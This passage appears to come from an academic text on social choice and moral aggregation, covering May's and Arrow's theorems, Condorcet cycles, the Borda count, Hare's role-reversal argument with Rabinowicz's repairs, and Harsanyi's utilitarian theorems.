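With two options, the counting rule is ordinary majority rule. Each person's attitude to the act is 1, 0 or −1, as before, and a rule turns the list of attitudes into a verdict of 1 (do it), 0 (a tie) or −1 (do not). May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. None of the conditions follows from the other three, because for each condition there is a rule that violates only that one. The examples here come from Hansen.

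| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every list of attitudes has exactly one verdict | Majority rule that returns both 1 and −1 when the numbers are equal |
| Anonymity | If people exchange attitudes, the verdict stays the same | Majority rule in which one person's vote counts twice |
| Neutrality | If everyone's attitude reverses, the verdict reverses | Do the act only if supporters are more than twice as numerous as opponents |
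| Positive responsiveness | If the verdict is 0 or 1 and one person becomes more favourable to the act, the verdict is 1 | A tie unless everyone agrees |

In the proof, anonymity and neutrality force a tie whenever equally many people are for and against the act, just as they did in two-person conflicts. Now suppose supporters outnumber opponents by three. If three supporters became indifferent, the verdict would be a tie. If they then returned to supporting the act one at a time, the first would break the tie in its favour, by positive responsiveness, and the other two couldn't undo that. By neutrality, the same reasoning gives a verdict against the act when opponents outnumber supporters.

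Unanimity, equal treatment and the two-person verdicts left nine possible tables for three people. Neutrality reduces these to three, and adding positive responsiveness leaves one.

Two of May's conditions are easier to accept for an election than for a moral verdict. Neutrality rules out favouring one option by default, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence as a case where doing so may be justified. Anonymity, like dropping the names in a two-person scheme, makes it impossible to tell generous acts from selfish ones.

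May's framework also leaves out strength of preference from the start. If everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule produces the largest total satisfaction because it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the total is largest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. In example A, the votes would then weigh 4, 3 and 2, and driving would win by 5 to 4. This is equivalent to the adding rule. The argument from total satisfaction therefore supports equal votes only where stakes are equal or where we have no idea how they differ.

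Another defence of counting, based on Condorcet's jury theorem, treats votes as evidence. Suppose three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question of fact correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. But the teacher's wish to cycle and John's wish to stop waiting are not guesses about the same fact, so the theorem gives no reason to side with the majority in example A.

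### Example B: three people, three options and a cycle

In example B, three people value three options as follows.

| | x | y | z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 0 | 3 | x, z, y |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 0 | y, x, z |
| Cal | 0 | 3 | 5 | z, y, x |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 | |

The options x, y and z could be three ways of giving Ann, Ben and Cal shares of 5, 3 and 0. Ben and Cal prefer y to x, so y beats x by two votes to one. Ann and Cal prefer z to y, so z beats y. Ann and Ben prefer x to z, so x beats z. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority verdicts form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, published in 1785.

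The totals are equal, so under the adding rule the three options tie. In each majority vote, the two winners together gain exactly what the loser gives up. Moving from x to y, for instance, gives Ben 2 and Cal 3 and costs Ann 5. (The strongest-claim rule also produces a cycle in example B, running in the opposite direction.)

Because of the cycle, someone who compares the options in pairs can end with any of them, depending on which pair she starts with. If she compares x with y and then the winner with z, she ends with z. Starting with y and z leads to x, and starting with x and z leads to y.

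Cycles are fairly rare in groups this small. There are 216 ways for three people to each rank three options without ties, and 12 of these, about 6 per cent, produce a majority cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share rises with the number of people and options. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much less likely.

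A rule that calls x, y and z equally good in example B has to violate independence, unanimity or transitivity somewhere else. The three-way tie is an obvious response, and treating people alike and options alike even seems to require it, since each option is one person's first choice, another's second and another's last. But suppose Ben and Cal change their minds only about x and y, so that Ben ranks x, y, z and Cal ranks z, x, y, while Ann still ranks x, z, y. Nobody has changed their mind about x and z, or about y and z, so by independence z must still tie with both x and y. Transitivity then makes x and y equally good, which violates unanimity because all three people now prefer x to y.

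### The same trouble with two people

Sen's liberal paradox needed only two people and three options, but it relied on protected choices. Even without protected choices, majority voting can fail to produce an ordering of three options for two people. Suppose Ann ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, and Ben ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so x beats y. They disagree about how z compares with x and with y, so z ties with both. But if z is as good as x, and x is better than y, then z should be better than y, not tied with it.

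Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, use this pair of rankings to show how limited the possible repairs are. Calling all three options equally good ignores the agreement that x is better than y. The ranking x, z, y follows Ann's preference between x and z but Ben's between y and z, although the two disagreements have the same form. The rankings x, y, z and z, x, y each settle both disagreements in one person's favor.

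Their short proof that no other ranking does better assumes a version of neutrality that applies across pairs of options, meaning that if people's preferences about one pair match their preferences about another, the verdicts must match too. If the rule follows Ann's preference in any one disagreement, then by neutrality it follows hers in all of them, so she is a dictator. The same holds for Ben. The only other possibility is that x and z tie. But x is better than y, so z must also be better than y. That verdict follows Ben's preference over Ann's, which makes Ben a dictator.

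### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem covers every rule that uses only rankings. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). People numbered 1 to *n* each rank a fixed set of options, possibly with ties. xRᵢy means that person *i* likes x at least as much as y, and xPᵢy means that person *i* strictly prefers x to y. R and P without a subscript describe the group's ranking, which a rule *f* derives from the list of individual rankings ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩.

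1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of complete and transitive rankings.
2. *Social ordering.* The result is always complete (for any x and y, xRy or yRx) and transitive (if xRy and yRz, then xRz).
3. *Weak Pareto.* If xPᵢy for every person *i*, then xPy.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Take any two lists of rankings and any options x and y. If each person has the same preference between x and y in both lists, then the group does too.
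5. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person *d* such that, for every list and all options x and y, xP_d y implies xPy.

Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

When there are only two options, majority rule meets every condition for any group of two or more people, but with three options no rule meets them all, even for two people. *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* includes a simple proof that the case of two people and three options implies the theorem for every larger finite group and every longer list of options.

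The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) takes a rule that satisfies conditions 1 to 4 and identifies the dictator in four steps.

1. *Suppose everyone ranks y either first or last. Then the group must rank y first or last too.* If it did not, some option, say x, would be at least as good as y for the group, and some other, say z, would be no better than y. Let everyone who doesn't already prefer z to x move z above x, leaving y where it is. Nobody's preference between x and y, or between y and z, has changed. By independence and transitivity, x is still at least as good as z for the group. But everyone now prefers z to x, so by weak Pareto z is better than x, which is a contradiction.
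2. *One person's move takes y from last to first.* Begin with everyone ranking y last, so that the group ranks it last. Let people move y to first place one at a time. Once everyone has done so, the group ranks y first. By step 1, y can't climb gradually, so at one person's move it jumps from last to first. Call this person Ben. Let Ann stand for everyone who moved y before him, and Cal for everyone who has not moved it yet.
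3. *Ben decides between x and z.* Let Ben rank x, y, z, and let Ann and Cal have any preferences they like between x and z. Everyone's preference between x and y is the same as just before Ben's move, when the group ranked y last, so x beats y. Everyone's preference between y and z is the same as just after his move, when the group ranked y first, so y beats z. By transitivity, x beats z. By independence, the position of y makes no difference to this, so the group prefers x to z whenever Ben does. The same argument works for any two options other than y.
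4. *Ben also decides between y and any other option.* Repeat steps 2 and 3 with z in place of y. They identify someone who decides between every two options other than z, including x and y. But Ben's move in step 2 changed the group's ranking of x and y while everyone else's stayed the same. So that person must be Ben. Choosing a different third option covers the remaining pairs, and Ben is a dictator.

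| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before Ben's move | y first | y last | y last | y last |
| Just after Ben's move | y first | y first | y last | y first |
| Step 3 | y first | x, y, z | y last | x, then y, then z |

For three people, we can also check every remaining rule. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, considers strict rankings of three options. There are 6²¹⁶ ways to assign a group ranking to each of the 216 combinations of individual rankings. Independence, weak Pareto and some simple consequences of transitivity reduce these to eight candidates: three dictatorships, majority rule, a rule that always sides with the minority, and three rules that each overrule one particular person unless everyone agrees. The five that are not dictatorships each produce a cycle for some combination of rankings. Example B alone eliminates majority rule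 and minority rule. With two people, the only candidates are "follow Ann" and "follow Ben".

### Giving up one condition at a time

A group can avoid the theorem's result if its members' rankings are similar enough. Suppose the flatmates Ana, Ben and Cora must decide whether music stops at nine, ten or midnight. Ana prefers it as late as possible, Ben prefers it as early as possible, and Cora likes ten best and midnight next. These rankings are *single-peaked*: each person has a favourite on a line from early to late, and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Ten beats both other times by two votes to one, and midnight beats nine. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings along the same line, majority rule always gives an ordering, with the favourite of the median person (here, Cora) at the top.

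No such line exists for example B, because every option is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked rankings nobody puts the middle option last. This pattern arises easily when the values are shares of a good and each person just wants a larger share. Restricting the rankings therefore helps little with many conflicts over who gets what, and those are the conflicts where someone might want a moral scheme. Discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a single line. Experimental opinion polls taken before and after group deliberation are consistent with this, but they provide little evidence about people whose interests are directly opposed.

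Single-peaked rankings don't guarantee transitive verdicts when a group has an even number of members. The rankings x, y, z and z, x, y are single-peaked along the line y, x, z, but they still gave intransitive verdicts. Hervé Moulin solves this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking. If the phantom ranks the options x, z, y, the group's ranking is also x, z, y. In a moral scheme, the phantom would amount to a standing presumption about which options are better, and someone would have to justify it.

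Another option is to require less than a complete ordering. Adler's Unanimity Rule does this and avoids cycles, but it gives no verdict when preferences conflict. A rule could instead require only that "better than" be transitive, and allow "equally good" not to be. The two-person majority verdicts above have this property. Sen showed that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree and who can each block any verdict they oppose. If the rule also treats people equally, the oligarchy has to include everyone, so one person's mild objection could prevent a verdict that a thousand others strongly favour.

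Someone who only has to choose an action could use a rule that picks a winner without ranking the other options. The natural winner would be an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote, but example B has no such option. *Plurality rule* counts only first choices, so it always produces a winner or a tie. Suppose 34 per cent of voters rank x, y, z, while 33 per cent rank y, z, x and 33 per cent rank z, y, x. Under plurality rule x wins, although 66 per cent of voters rank it last.

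Every way of picking a winner has this problem in example B. If the rule picks x, a majority prefers y to x. If z then became unavailable, a majority vote between x and y would choose y, even though z hadn't won. May's conditions don't help to decide among such rules. In a passage that Hansen quotes, Arrow observes that plurality voting and adding up ranks both satisfy all of these conditions when there are more than two options.

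The *Borda count* adds up ranks, but it doesn't satisfy independence. With three options, each person gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her last. Every option in example B gets 3 points. After Ben and Cal change their minds about x and y, x has 5 points, z has 3 and y has 1. This is a complete ordering, and it respects everyone's preference for x over y. But x used to tie with z and now beats it, although nobody has changed their mind about x and z.

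Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this is no defect. He thinks Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Maskin's weaker condition lets the verdict on two options also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. It still prevents one candidate from spoiling an election for another by splitting the vote. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several others that nearly all voting rules satisfy. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding one more condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, describes other rules that satisfy the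 weaker independence condition, so that condition alone does not rule out every alternative to the Borda count.

The number of options ranked between two others is a poor measure of how strongly a person prefers one to the other if somebody can choose which options are listed. Suppose Ann prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x, so the two options tie. Now add an option w that both consider worse than x, so that Ann ranks x, w, y and Ben ranks y, x, w. The Borda count gives x 3 points and y 2. If both instead consider w worse than y, with Ann ranking x, y, w and Ben ranking y, w, x, then y wins by 3 to 2. Adding w breaks the tie in both cases, even though it is nobody's first choice. Voters can exploit the same weakness by ranking a strong rival last. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. But even when everyone ranks honestly, the person who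 describes a moral problem can affect the result by choosing which alternatives to mention.

The last way out is to give the rule more information than rankings. Example B shows why this works. When we had only rankings, Ben and Cal could swap x and y without changing how they ranked either one against z. With numbers on a common scale, the swap also changes the gaps between those options and z. If Ben's values for x and y change places, he values x at 5 instead of 3, and so prefers it to z by 5 instead of 3. Independence, restated for numbers, then allows the rule to change its ranking of x and z. If Cal's values for x and y change places too, the totals are 13 for x, 8 for z and 3 for y. The adding rule ranks the options in that order and satisfies all of Arrow's conditions in their restated form.

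This approach requires us to compare people, which brings difficulties of measurement. It also allows more than one rule, since leximin satisfies the restated conditions as well. Hammond suggests that this indeterminacy could be a serious weakness of Sen's approach. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers reduced it considerably. They assumed that we can compare both levels and units, and kept Arrow's conditions with a stronger Pareto principle and equal treatment of people. They also required that someone who will be best off anyway not always get her way, and that people who are indifferent among all the options not affect the ranking. Every rule that meets these requirements is either leximin or the adding rule, except perhaps in how it ranks options with equal totals.

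### Do the conditions apply to a moral classification?

Arrow called his conditions value judgments. He had collective decisions in mind and wanted a rule that people could choose before they knew anyone's preferences. The economist Ian Little objected that if tastes changed, we would have a new world and a new ordering, which need not resemble the old one. The objection is reasonable for a single judgment about people as they are. It is less useful to someone with a two-person scheme, because a scheme is a rule for many cases and its user presumably wants similar cases to get similar verdicts.

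The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a procedure for weighing one person's moral values shouldn't have to handle every possible ranking, because a value such as fairness ranks any given options in only one way. Her argument doesn't apply to a scheme that takes people's preferences as inputs, because people can change how they rank the same options.

Feldman and Serrano's proof needs only one fixed set of preferences, with neutrality in place of independence. Paul Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about a box of 100 chocolates and two hungry people. If the first person has all 100, many would think it better to give one to the second. The first person opposes this change and the second favours it. But the same is true of any change that leaves the second person with all 100, so by neutrality that would be an improvement too. Feldman and Serrano reply that we can avoid this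 by not calling the first transfer an improvement, and that any rule that counts preferences without weighing them is neutral. They are right about counting, but this makes Samuelson's example an objection to counting as well, because a moral judge has good reason to care how many chocolates each person already has.

Considering facts about equality or rights is not enough to escape Arrow's own theorem, because his independence condition, unlike neutrality, already allows a rule to use them when it compares two options. There is still a dictator, and these facts can affect the verdict only when the dictator is indifferent.

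The demand for an ordering is harder to give up in ethics than in politics. James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting a group to be consistent as an individual is, and an electorate may manage without a consistent ranking as long as it reaches decisions. But if "better" describes the options themselves, it is hard to see how y could be better than x, x better than z, and z better than y. Hammond also argues for an ordering, without assuming one at the start. He proves that if a moral theory gives advice at every stage of every possible decision, never reverses its advice as the decision unfolds, and considers only consequences, then anyone who follows it will choose as if from a ranking. The argument won't persuade people who think that more than consequences matter.

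Independence is the condition a moral judge has the least reason to accept. Arrow defended it partly by arguing that we can observe people's preferences only among available options, and others have defended it because rules that violate it encourage strategic voting. Neither reason matters much to someone judging a described case who already knows what everyone prefers. The condition can also exclude morally relevant information. In Fleurbaey's example, one person has ten apples and two oranges, and another has three apples and eleven oranges. To learn whether either envies the other, we have to ask how each would feel about swapping baskets, which is a third option. Independence prevents us from using the answer when we compare the present distribution with one in which an apple and an orange have changed hands.

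How much Arrow's theorem constrains a two-person scheme therefore depends mostly on the scheme's inputs. If the scheme uses only rankings, the theorem applies once there are three options, even with only two people. A scheme that follows the stronger of two preferences also uses their strengths, so it is outside Arrow's framework. Its user can keep unanimity, independence and a complete ordering in larger groups by adding the strengths. If she instead counts how many people prefer each option, she discards the strengths that settled her two-person cases, and the cycle in example B returns.

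## Taking each person's place in turn

Adding the strengths of people's preferences avoids the cycle in example B, but leximin avoids it too, so this is a weak reason for adding. Hare offered a more ambitious reason, arguing that anyone who makes a moral judgment and fully imagines being each person it affects will reach the verdict that adding gives. His argument starts with two people, and he thought it extended to larger groups with little extra work.

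### Hare's method for two people

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare describes a motorist who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The cyclist would mildly prefer that no one move it. Suppose the motorist's preference for moving the bicycle has a strength of +5, and the cyclist's preference against it has a strength of −2. The motorist then reasons in four steps.

1. *Universalize.* If the motorist judges that she ought to move the bicycle, she prescribes moving it in every situation with the same general features, whoever occupies each position. In one of these situations, she is the cyclist and somebody else wants to park.
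2. *Imagine.* She pictures herself in the cyclist's position, with the cyclist's character, beliefs and desires instead of her own.
3. *Acquire a matching preference.* She realises that in that position she would have a preference of −2. She therefore now has a preference of −2 about what should happen in that imagined case.
4. *Weigh.* Her prescription must be the same for both cases. She tries extending her +5 to the imagined case, where it meets −2 and prevails. She concludes that she ought to move the bicycle.

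Hare compares this with the case of a motorist who also owns the bicycle and finds moving it slightly inconvenient. She would simply weigh one of her desires against another.

Taking each person's place can lead someone to reject a moral judgment even before anyone measures the strength of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives an earlier example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B judges that he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to C imprisoning him, which he is unlikely to accept. Hare held that the argument works even if B owes nothing, because B must also prescribe for the case in which he is in A's position.

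The third step is harder to accept. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named it *Conditional Reflection*. The principle is that if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Hare argued that this follows from the meaning of "I", because to think of someone in an imagined case as me is already to want that person's preferences satisfied. But Rabinowicz points out that I can know I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist without now wanting to cause pain in that case. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, uses one of Hare's own arguments against him. Hare held that speakers can always use an evaluative word purely to describe, and he did not show that "I" is any different.

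Rabinowicz (2010), in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), gives the example of a thief who admits that he would take the theft very hard if he were Jones, but adds that he doesn't care about Jones. The thief is callous but not contradicting himself. At most, rationality seems to require Conditional Reflection of people who care about themselves in every situation they might be in. The rest of Hare's argument needs it, so we will grant it.

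### The gap that a third person reveals

Hare claimed that conflicts among any number of people "will reduce themselves" to conflicts within one person, given full knowledge of everyone's preferences. Example A tests this claim. The teacher has a preference of +4 for cycling in the actual situation. After imagining being John, the teacher acquires a preference of −3 about the case in which the two have changed places. After imagining being Mary, the teacher also acquires a preference of −2 about a third case.

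G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed a gap here, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. When someone is torn between two desires about the same situation, satisfying one frustrates the other. But the teacher's three preferences are about three different situations. Cycling to work today satisfies the +4 preference and frustrates neither of the others, because the teacher is not John or Mary. The teacher therefore does not yet have conflicting preferences to weigh.

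Universalizability requires the teacher to prescribe the same thing for all three situations, which creates a separate conflict for each imagined position.

| Situation | Teacher's preference about it | Extending the +4 to it |
|---|---|---|
| The actual situation | +4 | no conflict |
| In John's position | −3 | +4 prevails |
| In Mary's position | −2 | +4 prevails |

The +4 therefore survives everywhere, and the verdict is to cycle, although the strengths add up to −1. Extending John's −3 instead would fail, because it would conflict with the stronger +4 in the actual situation. In general, a preference survives this procedure only if no opposing preference is stronger. At this point, then, the procedure Hare presented as a route to the adding rule is the strongest-claim rule.

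Persson's example has one motorist and two cyclists who all want the same parking space. The cyclists' desires are equally strong, and the motorist's is stronger than either but less than twice as strong. Hare's original case could not show the problem, because the two rules always agree when there is only one motorist and one cyclist.

### Living every role, or having an equal chance of each

In an essay published before *Moral Thinking*, Hare adopted the philosopher C. I. Lewis's idea that we should imagine occupying everyone's situation, one at a time and "in random order". He returned to it in his reply to Persson. Suppose the same situation recurs in some possible world, and I have a different role each time. If I expected to be the teacher, then John, then Mary, and the teacher had to make the same choice every time, I would have some reason to consider all three preferences together.

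Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that this depends on a controversial view of personal identity, since I would have to remain the same person despite complete breaks in my body and mental life. The preferences would also still be about three separate occasions, while the motorist is asking what to do on only one.

Hare suggested that the episodes could be vivid dreams, but Rabinowicz argues that a dream is a poor substitute. While dreaming that I am a prisoner, I may desperately want to be freed, but care much less about it when I am awake. Conditional Reflection then fails. Taking turns may also change what is right. A group might reasonably ask each member to make a sacrifice if everyone will have a turn, but this doesn't show that it may ask the same of the only member who will ever be in that position.

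Persson's repair comes from Harsanyi. The teacher pretends not to know which of the three situations is actual and gives each a probability of one third. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so the teacher should drive. Persson saw that this fits badly with Hare's project, because Hare wanted moral judgments to rest on all the relevant information and this procedure requires the teacher to ignore a known fact. Rabinowicz adds that if we only pretend to accept the premises, we can only pretend to accept the conclusion. Krzysztof Saja later proposed treating all three situations as certain to occur, but this is also a pretence.

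These objections are serious for Hare, who thought the result followed from logic and the facts alone, but less so for someone who adopts the equal chance as a device for being impartial. That person can admit the equal chance is a pretence, but then needs a moral argument for using it.

### The smallest change that makes the preferences uniform

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg propose a repair that needs no pretence. They write the teacher's preferences about the three situations as a list, (+4, −3, −2). A moral judgment requires the same preference about each situation, so the teacher must replace this list with (*x*, *x*, *x*). They suggest choosing the *x* that changes the original list as little as possible, just as a person who has to revise her beliefs should keep as many as she can.

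We then need a way to measure the size of a change. The measure must treat the three positions alike, but many measures meet this requirement. If the original preferences are *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, three natural choices are as follows.

- *Squared distance* adds up the squares (*v*ᵢ − *x*)². Raising *x* slightly changes this total at the rate −2Σ(*v*ᵢ − *x*), which is zero when *x* is the mean. (Ordinary straight-line distance is the square root of the total, so it is smallest at the same *x*.)
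- *Absolute distance* adds up the gaps |*v*ᵢ − *x*|. Raising *x* slightly brings it closer to every value above it and takes it equally far from every value below it. This helps as long as more values lie above *x* than below, so the best *x* is the median.
- *Largest distance* considers only the biggest gap. That gap is smallest when *x* is equally far from the highest and lowest values, so the best *x* is the midpoint of the extremes.

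| Original preferences | Squared: mean | Absolute: median | Largest: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, 0, −3 | +1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Example A: +4, −3, −2 | −1/3 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Neither student minds much: +6, −1, −1 | +4/3 | −1 | +2.5 |
| Only John is waiting: +4, −3 | +0.5 | anything from −3 to +4 | +0.5 |

Rabinowicz gives the values in the first row and notes that the median would still be 0 if the +6 were any larger number. Squared distance produces the verdict Hare wanted in example A. It also does so with more than two options, because the uniform value for each option is then the average of the values people give it.

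Rabinowicz isn't sure that we should minimise changes to preferences at all. Someone who gives up a belief loses something she took to be true, but giving up a preference involves no such loss, unless preferences are beliefs about what is valuable. Perhaps the best reason to minimise changes is that larger ones take more mental effort, which seems a weak basis for deciding what the teacher owes to John and Mary.

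### Each distance corresponds to a rule

Rabinowicz links only squared distance to a moral theory, but a short derivation links each of the three distances to one of the rules for example A. We need only the sign of *x*, because that gives the verdict.

The mean has the same sign as the total, so squared distance gives the same verdict as the adding rule. The median is positive if more than half of the people favour the act and negative if more than half oppose it, so absolute distance gives the same verdict as the counting rule if nobody is indifferent. The midpoint of the extremes is positive if the strongest supporter's preference is stronger than the strongest opponent's, so it gives the same verdict as the strongest-claim rule.

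The median may not match the counting rule when some people are indifferent. With strengths of +1, 0 and 0, the median is 0, but the counting rule favours the act by one to zero. Removing indifferent people before taking the median restores the match.

All three results follow from one formula. Let the distance be the sum of |*v*ᵢ − *x*|ᵏ, where *k* is greater than 1. Increasing *x* slightly from 0 reduces the supporters' terms and increases the opponents', each in proportion to |*v*ᵢ|ᵏ⁻¹. The best *x* is therefore positive exactly when the sum of the supporters' strengths, each raised to the power *k* − 1, exceeds the same sum for the opponents.

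With *k* = 2, this is the adding rule. As *k* approaches 1, the power approaches 0 and every strength counts as 1, which gives the counting rule. As *k* grows, the strongest preference increasingly dominates. In example A with *k* = 3, 4² = 16 is greater than 3² + 2² = 13, so the teacher should cycle. The verdict changes when *k* is about 2.5. But for any fixed *k*, enough weak preferences can outweigh a strong one, which never happens under the strongest-claim rule.

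The formula also suggests why squared distance gives the utilitarian result, a puzzle that Rabinowicz leaves open. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, which favours spreading people's frustration evenly. This seems to express a concern for fairness, whereas utilitarians don't care how frustration is spread. But the extra weight only makes strong preferences count for more, in proportion to their strength. Under absolute distance, everyone pulls *x* towards their own value with equal force, however strong their preference is. Under squared distance, when *x* is at zero, each person's pull is proportional to the strength of their preference.

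With two people, the mean and the midpoint are the same number, so minimizing squared distance and minimizing the largest distance give the same result. Minimizing total absolute distance doesn't pick out a single value. If the strengths are +3 and −2, every *x* from −2 to +3 gives a total of 5. This matches how the three rules behave in two-person conflicts. Someone could therefore accept both Hare's verdict about the bicycle and the principle of minimal change without having any reason to favor adding preferences over following the strongest one.

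### Extending every preference at once

Daniel Elstein suggested another repair, which stays closer to Hare's description. The teacher extends all three preferences at once, instead of extending one at a time and seeing whether it survives. Each becomes a *pro tanto* prescription, one that carries some weight but that others can outweigh. The teacher now has conflicting preferences of +4, −3 and −2 about each situation, which add up to −1.

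Rabinowicz doesn't know what justifies the extension. The teacher needs a universal verdict in the end, but this doesn't explain why each preference should become universal first. The last step also assumes that a person should settle conflicts among her own desires by adding them up. If she should instead follow her strongest desire, the same three preferences favour cycling.

In *Moral Thinking*, a review of Hare's book in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel objects that there is more than one way to combine such preferences, and that maximising expected satisfaction may not be right even for a single individual. He also denies that the logic of moral words could determine how to combine them. A libertarian and a socialist can both apply their principles universally and still disagree about taxation, because they value liberty and equality differently. Nagel thinks Hare built into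 his account of moral language the moral intuition that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good, which the libertarian and the socialist need not share.

Zeno Vendler thought the gap did not exist. He argued that when the teacher imagines being John, she imagines the actual situation from another perspective, not a new situation. All three preferences then concern the same situation, so they conflict without any extension. Rabinowicz finds this view attractive but thinks it undermines an earlier step. Conditional Reflection expresses a person's concern for herself in situations she might be in. If the "I" that moves between perspectives is an empty frame of consciousness rather than the teacher, her concern for herself gives her no reason to take on John's preference.

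Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, similarly traces Hare's difficulty to his treating conflicts between people as if they were conflicts within one person. The decision-maker has to regard other people's motives as her own, but Coetzee argues that they are not properly hers. A weaker version of Hare's argument may still work. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends one that places important constraints on moral judgments but does not lead to utilitarianism by itself.

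### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Hare's argument does not support the adding step. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took this step for granted. They credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it.

Harsanyi published the first of his two arguments in 1953. In a later essay, Harsanyi illustrates it with a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is doing well under capitalism. This is a personal preference, not a moral judgment. It would become a moral judgment if he chose as though he had the same chance of occupying every position in society. Harsanyi assumes that a rational person facing a risk maximises expected utility. With *n* equally likely positions, this is

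(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*.

The observer therefore chooses the option with the highest average utility. If the number of people is fixed, this option also has the highest total utility.

Suppose, as before, that driving would leave the teacher, John and Mary with welfare of 2, 6 and 7, and cycling with 6, 3 and 5. The averages are 5 and about 4.67, so Harsanyi's observer chooses driving. But the result depends on the observer's attitude to risk as well as the equal chances.

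| What the observer aims for | Choice | Rule with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The highest average | drive (5 against 4.67) | adding rule |
| The better chance of coming out ahead | drive (2 positions out of 3) | counting rule |
| The smallest possible regret | cycle (at most 3, against 4) | strongest-claim rule |
| The best worst position | cycle (3 against 2) | leximin |

Regret here means how much better off the observer would have been under the other option. An observer who chose driving and turned out to be the teacher would lose 4, while one who chose cycling would lose at most 3. With two options, the observer's largest possible regret always comes from turning out to be the person with the strongest preference.

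John Rawls used a very similar device, his "veil of ignorance", and reached a non-utilitarian conclusion. Harsanyi attributes the difference to Rawls's decision rule, under which people behind the veil choose the option whose worst position is better than that of any other option. He considers this rule highly irrational and its practical consequences absurd. Expected utility has a stronger claim to be a general theory of rational choice than any of the alternatives in the table. But a better theory of individual risk won't remove someone's doubt that we should treat risks to different people like risks to one person.

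### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published another argument, which doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. It concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and rests on three assumptions.

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
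3. The moral ranking passes the unanimity test for lotteries, and if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good.

Under the first two assumptions, we can represent each person's preferences by a utility scale *U*ᵢ, and the moral ranking by a scale *W*. These are *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If Ana is indifferent between a sure outcome and an even chance of two others, for example, the utility of the sure outcome lies halfway between theirs. Harsanyi proved that the moral scale must be a weighted sum,

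*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ,

up to a constant, with every weight positive. Adding a requirement of equal treatment makes the weights equal.

A case with two people shows where the sum comes from. The pair (2, 0) stands for an outcome that gives Ana a utility of 2 and Ben 0, and *W*(2, 0) is its moral value. We set *W*(0, 0) at 0 and assume that all the outcomes we need are available.

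- Toss a coin between (2, 0) and (0, 0). Ana's expected utility is 1 and Ben's is 0, so both are indifferent between the toss and the sure outcome (1, 0). By the third assumption, the two are equally good. By the second, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its outcomes, so *W*(1, 0) = ½*W*(2, 0).
- By the same reasoning, *W*(0, 1) = ½*W*(0, 2).
- Toss a coin between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each person's expected utility is 1, so the toss is as good as (1, 1). Therefore *W*(1, 1) = ½*W*(2, 0) + ½*W*(0, 2), which equals *W*(1, 0) + *W*(0, 1).

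The value of benefiting both people is thus the sum of the values of benefiting each. Repeating the argument with other probabilities and more people gives the general result.

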